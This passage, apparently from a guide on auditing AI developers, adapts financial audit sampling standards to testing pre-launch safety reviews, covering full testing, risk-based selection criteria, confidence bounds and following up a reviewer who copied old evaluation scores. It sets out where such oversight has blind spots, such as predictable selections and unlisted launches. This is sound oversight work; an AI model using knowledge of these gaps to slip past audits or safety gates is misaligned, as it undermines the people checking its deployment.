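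Audit Assistant gives an example close in size to the illustration. A small estate agency has no division of duties, so the auditor has no controls to rely on and decides to examine 60 receipts. The agency issued only 40 that year, so the auditor examines them all.

Testing every item is preferable when the population is small, the items differ, a single failure could be serious and other evidence is limited. All four conditions usually hold for a year's model launches. At a developer of this size, the auditor should check that a review exists for every launch and preceded it. Both GAO's guidance, which uses the word "may", and the PCAOB's advice on weighing cost against uncertainty allow this.

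This quick check takes 80 hours for 40 launches. The auditor can reserve slower tests, such as rerunning evaluations, for a few launches chosen by risk, as long as the audit report presents the two sets of results separately.

A developer can speed up the quick check by including in each review the hash of the snapshot it covers and a system-generated signing time. A script can then compare all 40 reviews with the deployment log in minutes, though it would not show whether the executive who signed had read the report. Several of the firms that the FRC reviewed are already moving from sampling towards analysing whole sets of account data, but they said poor data often prevents it.

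An automatic gate that blocks any model without an approved review from running would change the test again. The auditor would examine the gate, try to get an unapproved model past it, and find out who could have switched it off or altered its code during the year. GAO warns that a control built into software may be ineffective if the controls around that software are weak.

### What can still go wrong in a complete test

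Testing every item removes sampling risk, but the auditor can still make mistakes. Suppose the auditor has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each unreviewed launch, perhaps by accepting a report that covers an earlier snapshot. With ten unreviewed launches, as in the illustration, the auditor would have a 40% chance of passing at least one. A colleague can estimate how often this happens by rechecking some of the passes. Fatigue may make mistakes more likely, because later reviews get less attention.

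Testing every item on a list also doesn't find the items missing from it. Anthropic's July 2026 search of its cyber evaluations covered every run on its list and still missed an incident. The statement "We tested 100%" can therefore mislead readers. It would be better to state that the auditor tested all 40 launches found by reconciling the inventory with named records, and that ten had no review. That result needs no confidence level, because the auditor isn't projecting it beyond those 40 launches.

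### A year with no launches

If a developer made no launches in the year, its review never operated and the auditor has no instances of it to test. The deviation rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, so reporting "no deviations" would be wrong. The auditor can still assess the design of the review, or ask staff to walk through it with an old model. But GAO distinguishes a control that an organisation uses from one that exists only in a manual, and a walkthrough can't show that staff would follow the review process under commercial pressure.

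A report of no launches needs more testing than any other count, because the developer may have an inventory that nobody fills in. A developer that reports 40 launches has at least shown that its inventory works for some events. Before accepting a count of zero, the auditor has to search server logs, access groups and compute reservations for unrecorded launches. A large developer is unlikely to have had none, given how often prompts and filters change.

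A count of zero is more plausible when it covers only one type of launch. If a developer released no flagship all year but reviewed 36 smaller changes, the auditor can report on those changes, but the steps reserved for flagships, such as outside testing, remain untested. A good result from last year can't replace that testing, because GAO expects auditors to test the controls they need for a year's conclusion during that year.

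### Combining several controls

Auditors can save effort by testing several controls on the same items. For each launch, they could check for a safety review, a security review, a legal approval and a published model card at the same time. GAO encourages this, but has auditors evaluate each type of test separately.

Combining the results for several controls can hide a serious failure in one of them. Forty launches with four required steps make 160 operations. Suppose staff skipped the safety review ten times and never missed the other three steps. The combined failure rate would be 10 in 160, or about 6%, which is within a 10% tolerance, but the rate for the safety review would be 10 in 40, or 25%. The population for each control is 40 launches, however many other steps the auditor checks at the same time.

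Merging teams can cause a similar problem. Suppose four research teams each make 12 launches a year. Each team needs two to four tests if it is treated separately, for a total of 8 to 16. If the teams are merged into one population of 48, they fall near the weekly row and need only five to nine tests in total. GAO would allow the merger if the teams' reviews were parts of one overall system, and they may appear to be if everyone uses the same form. But if one team had skipped all 12 of its reviews, a random sample of five from the merged list would miss every one of them 22% of the time. Testing two launches from each team would be certain to find the problem.

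## Choosing launches by risk

An auditor can quickly check that a safety review exists and came before the launch. Checking that staff did everything the review required takes longer. In the illustration, suppose the developer's rule lists the dangerous-capability tests that reviewers must run, and the auditor wants to confirm from the raw logs that they ran each one on the right snapshot. At three working days a launch, the 30 launches with reviews would take 90 working days. An auditor who doesn't have that long can sensibly use risk to choose which reviews to examine closely, but this limits what the auditor can conclude about the others.

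### Specific items and samples

The PCAOB's AS 1105 gives auditors three ways to select what to test: all items, specific items or a sample. The FRC's British version of the international standard, ISA 500, lets auditors combine them. (The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB, is revising the international text. Comments on the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) close on 15 December.)

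The PCAOB defines selecting specific items as testing every item that has a characteristic the auditor has specified. The characteristic might be a value above a certain amount, or something that makes the item important to the test, such as being unusual, being prone to risk or having a history of error. An auditor who specifies "internal models that can change production code" therefore has to test all of them, not just the ones that look interesting.

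In a sample, by contrast, every item has a chance of selection, so the result is evidence about the items the auditor left out. The PCAOB says auditors cannot project results from specifically selected items to the whole population, and the FRC adds that testing such items provides no evidence about the rest.

Even if the riskiest launches pass, safer ones may fail, because staff may take less care over launches that attract little attention. In the illustration, all four flagships had reviews, but half the internal deployments had none.

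The AICPA guide chapter *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* shows how to combine the methods. In its example, a company has bought $2 million of equipment and buildings, in five large purchases totalling $1.6 million and 400 small ones totalling $400,000. The auditor tests all five large purchases, then decides whether to sample the small ones. That decision depends on the risk of error in the remaining $400,000, not on having covered 80% of the money. If other work suggests that the risk is low, the auditor may leave the small purchases untested.

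An AI developer could similarly point out that the auditor had tested the models handling 95% of its traffic, but that would be less reassuring than the accountant's 80%. The company can't have overstated the small purchases by more than $400,000 in total, while the harm from a launch with few users has no such limit.

### What the internal auditors' standards add

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the head of internal audit to base the audit plan on a documented risk assessment, updated at least once a year. If the plan leaves out a high-risk area, the head must explain why to the board and senior management. For each audit, the auditors must identify the significant risks, consider fraud specifically and decide which risks to review first.

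Under the guidance that accompanies these requirements, a plan to use sampling should state the population, the sample size and whether the auditor can project the results. This is useful for launches because the auditor has to decide whether the results can be projected before knowing whether they are good.

The IIA also publishes Topical Requirements, which set the minimum an audit must cover for particular risks. In December 2025, none covered AI. In *Topical Requirements Raise the Standard*, Seeuws and Stroebel Powers (2025) explained that this was because there was not yet agreement on how organisations should govern and control AI. Internal auditors therefore had a duty to choose launches by risk without an IIA requirement specifying which features make a model launch risky.

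### Six criteria that an auditor can check

The proposed criteria below adapt the PCAOB's approach to model launches. Each depends on a fact an auditor can obtain from records. The cut-offs are invented examples.

| Criterion | Fact to obtain | Example of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Scores on the same tests, at the same settings, for this version and the last one fully assessed | A rise of 10 percentage points on any dangerous-capability test |
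| New tools or permissions | Dated entries in the access-control records | Any new ability to run code, spend money or reach the internet |
| Changed safeguards | History of filter settings on every route of access | Any filter that staff removed, loosened or bypassed |
| Compressed schedule | Time from saving the final snapshot to the first user request | Less than half the developer's usual time for that type of launch |
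| Claimed exemption | The written decision and its date | Any exemption from all or part of the review |
| Privileged internal use | Permissions and request logs of internal accounts | Any model that can change production code or training data |

A launch that meets a criterion has not necessarily gone wrong. If the developer usually takes 20 days to launch an update but took only six days for one, the reviewers may have cut corners or the change may have been trivial, and the short schedule is a reason to find out which.

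The auditor should test any launch that meets at least one cut-off. A points system can rank launches badly, though it would be tidier. Suppose each criterion is worth one point and the auditor tests launches with three or more. A chatbot update with better scores, a new search tool and a hurried schedule would be tested, while an internal agent that has been able to alter training data for months might score only one point and go untested. Points are more useful for deciding which of the selected launches to test first.

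The auditor should write down the criteria and the reason for each cut-off before opening the review files. Financial auditors often neglect this. In its review of seven large firms, the FRC found that auditors rarely recorded why they had chosen particular items. When they did, they usually gave only a size, such as everything above half of a standard error threshold, without explaining why half was the right level. "We tested the flagships" would have the same weakness if the auditor had no reason beyond their prominence. (The FRC did praise one audit in which the team understood the population well, chose items by risk and documented its reasoning.)

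### The developer's own risk rating

Many developers will already have rated their launches as low, medium or high risk, but the rating is often part of the process under audit. A launch wrongly rated low risk may get a shorter review, and if the auditor tests only high-risk launches to save time, the same mistake would keep it out of the auditor's selection. Staff also have a reason to prefer low ratings if a high one means weeks of extra work.

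A launch that staff never entered in the inventory probably has no rating. In the illustration, an auditor who sorted launches by the developer's rating would have left out the ten unlisted events.

The IIA says that internal auditors should rely on management's information about risk only if they have concluded that the organisation's risk management works. An auditor who is still testing the launch review can't yet have concluded that it works, so they can use the developer's risk rating to add launches to the selection, but not to remove them. Disagreements between the rating and the six criteria are also worth investigating. If a launch rated low risk meets three of the criteria, either the criteria are too sensitive or the rating is wrong.

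### A plan for the year in the illustration

The ten unlisted events in the illustration are already deviations because nobody reviewed them before launch. The auditor investigates all ten to find out who launched each model, what it could do and whether it is still running.

The auditor can use the criteria to decide where to start. The three coding agents and the model that generates training data come first if they have privileged access. The two helpful-only models, which comply with any request, meet the criterion for changed safeguards. If any of the ten is still in use, the auditor should tell management immediately instead of waiting for the final report.

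For the 30 listed launches, the auditor examines the test logs as follows:

- All four flagships, because each brought a large gain in capability.
- All six internal deployments, because they have privileged access and because staff left the other six internal deployments out of the inventory.
- Eight launches drawn at random from the remaining seven variants and 13 updates.

This plan covers 18 launches and takes 54 working days instead of 90. It assumes that none of the remaining 20 meets a cut-off. If one did, the auditor would test it individually and exclude it from the random draw, because the PCAOB does not count items chosen for individual testing as part of the sampled population.

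Suppose the auditor finds no deviations among the eight. With six deviations among the 20, the chance that all of them are in the 12 untested launches is:

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) = 665,280 / 27,907,200 = 2.4%

For five, it is:

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 95,040 / 1,860,480 = 5.1%

At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore rule out six or more deviations among the 20 launches, but not five. Testing a ninth launch without finding a deviation would rule out five as well, because nine tests would have a 3.0% chance of missing all five. Ruling out two or more would require testing 16 of the 20 without finding any.

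| Group | Launches | Tested | Deviations found | Conclusion the test supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted events | 10 | 10 | 10 | None of the ten had a review before launch |
| Listed flagships | 4 | 4 | 0 | Staff ran the required tests for all four |
| Listed internal deployments | 6 | 6 | 0 | Staff ran the required tests for all six; this is no evidence about unlisted ones |
| Listed variants and updates | 20 | 8 | 0 | No deviations in the eight; at 95% confidence, at most five in the 20 |

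The auditor knows of ten deviations among the year's 40 launches and can say with 95% confidence that there were no more than 15, which puts the rate between 25% and 37.5%. The report should give this range alongside the separate results. The 95% confidence level applies only to the variants and updates, because the auditor tested every launch in the other groups.

The FRC allows auditors to project a sample's results only to the group from which they drew it. An auditor who ignored this rule and treated all 18 tested launches as one random sample from the 30 listed would calculate that at most three could be deviations, when the correct maximum is five. The auditor would be wrongly using the ten launches chosen by risk as evidence about the untested variants and updates.

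The result for the 20 also doesn't apply separately to variants or updates. If the eight included three of the seven variants, the auditor could not rule out deviations in as many as three of the seven. A customer who cares only about variants would need a larger sample of them.

### Blind spots, predictable choices and small updates

Choosing launches by risk depends on what the auditor considers risky. The FRC's version of ISA 500 notes that choosing specific items by judgement carries nonsampling risk, which a larger sample can't reduce. If the auditor doesn't realise that a new way of storing past conversations can change a model's behaviour, the auditor's criteria won't cover the update that introduced it. That update still has a 40% chance of being selected in the random draw.

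Staff may also learn which launches auditors examine. If auditors closely examine every model launched with new permissions, a team might wait until a week after launch to grant them, or give them to the employee who runs the model instead.

The auditor can make this harder by keeping the selection and the cut-offs private until requesting the files. The IIA's standards limit how much an internal auditor can withhold, because they require auditors to tell management an audit's objectives, scope and timing. But the auditor can announce in March that a review of the year's launches will begin in April without saying which launches it will examine.

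The auditor could also use rotation to guarantee that every team has at least one launch tested every three years. Random sampling alone can miss a team that rarely launches anything. If a team makes one small update a year and the auditor always draws eight launches from 20, the team has a 60% chance of avoiding selection each year and a 22% chance of avoiding it three years running. The IIA lists the time since the last audit as one possible reason for choosing an area. The auditor should test the launches chosen by rotation in addition to the random sample and report them separately. A team that had its turn this year should stay in next year's random draw, because otherwise its staff would know that nobody was going to check their work.

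The selection is still partly predictable, because staff can guess that the auditor will test a flagship. An unexpected selection also can't improve a review that staff finished months ago. Any given small update still has a 60% chance of going untested that year, and a small update can do serious harm, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did. Selecting that update for this test would not have exposed the problem, because the problem was in the design of OpenAI's review. Random selection also can't select a launch that is missing from the list.

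### When a test finds a deviation

Suppose one of the eight sampled launches fails. Its review reports a score for hacking ability, but the logs show that nobody ran the test on that snapshot. The reviewer had copied the score from the previous version's report.

The deviation weakens the statistical conclusion. If nine of the 20 launches were deviations, a sample of eight would contain at most one only 2.5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out nine or more. With eight deviations, the probability is 5.4%, which is too high to rule out eight. The highest plausible number of deviations among the 20 launches is therefore eight, whereas it would have been five if the sample had contained none.

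The FRC requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation. The IIA suggests repeatedly asking why it happened, with help from managers who know the process. In this case, the reviewer might explain that the testing computers were out of service for two weeks in August and a manager had told reviewers to reuse old scores until the computers were working again.

The FRC says that when deviations share a feature, such as a location, a product line or a period of time, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and test those too. The auditor has found only one deviation so far, but the same approach makes sense because the manager's instruction probably affected other reviews. The auditor would look up every launch, in all the groups, that staff reviewed during those two weeks, and every other launch that manager was responsible for.

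Suppose this search identifies four of the 12 untested variants and updates, and two of them also have copied scores. The auditor now knows of three deviations among the 20 launches. The auditor chose the four extra launches for their connection to the August failure, so they can't be added to the random sample to recalculate the rate. The original sample is still consistent with up to eight deviations in total, including the three already found. The auditor could test the remaining eight launches in 24 working days and replace the estimate with an exact count.

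The developer may argue that the August failure was a one-off and should not count against the rest of the year. The FRC defines an anomaly as a deviation that is demonstrably unrepresentative, and expects anomalies to be extremely rare. Before treating the failure as an anomaly, the auditor needs to be highly certain, based on further testing, that the problem does not affect the remaining items. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* warns that an error with an unusual cause may be a sign of other unusual errors. The computers might never fail again, but a manager who allowed copied scores in August might have allowed a different shortcut in November. If the manager knew that reviewers were presenting old scores as new, the auditor should also consider fraud.

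The audit report should identify the launch that went ahead without a hacking test and explain what the model could do, who used it, why the test was missing and which other launches the same cause affected. The auditor should not replace these details with a failure rate. One failure in 18 tested launches is 5.6%, but that figure mixes launches chosen by risk with launches chosen at random, and it could make the failure seem close to acceptable.

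If the developer runs the missing test before the audit ends, the IIA's standards require the auditor to acknowledge this in the final report. The launch remains a deviation, because people used the model before the developer ran the test.
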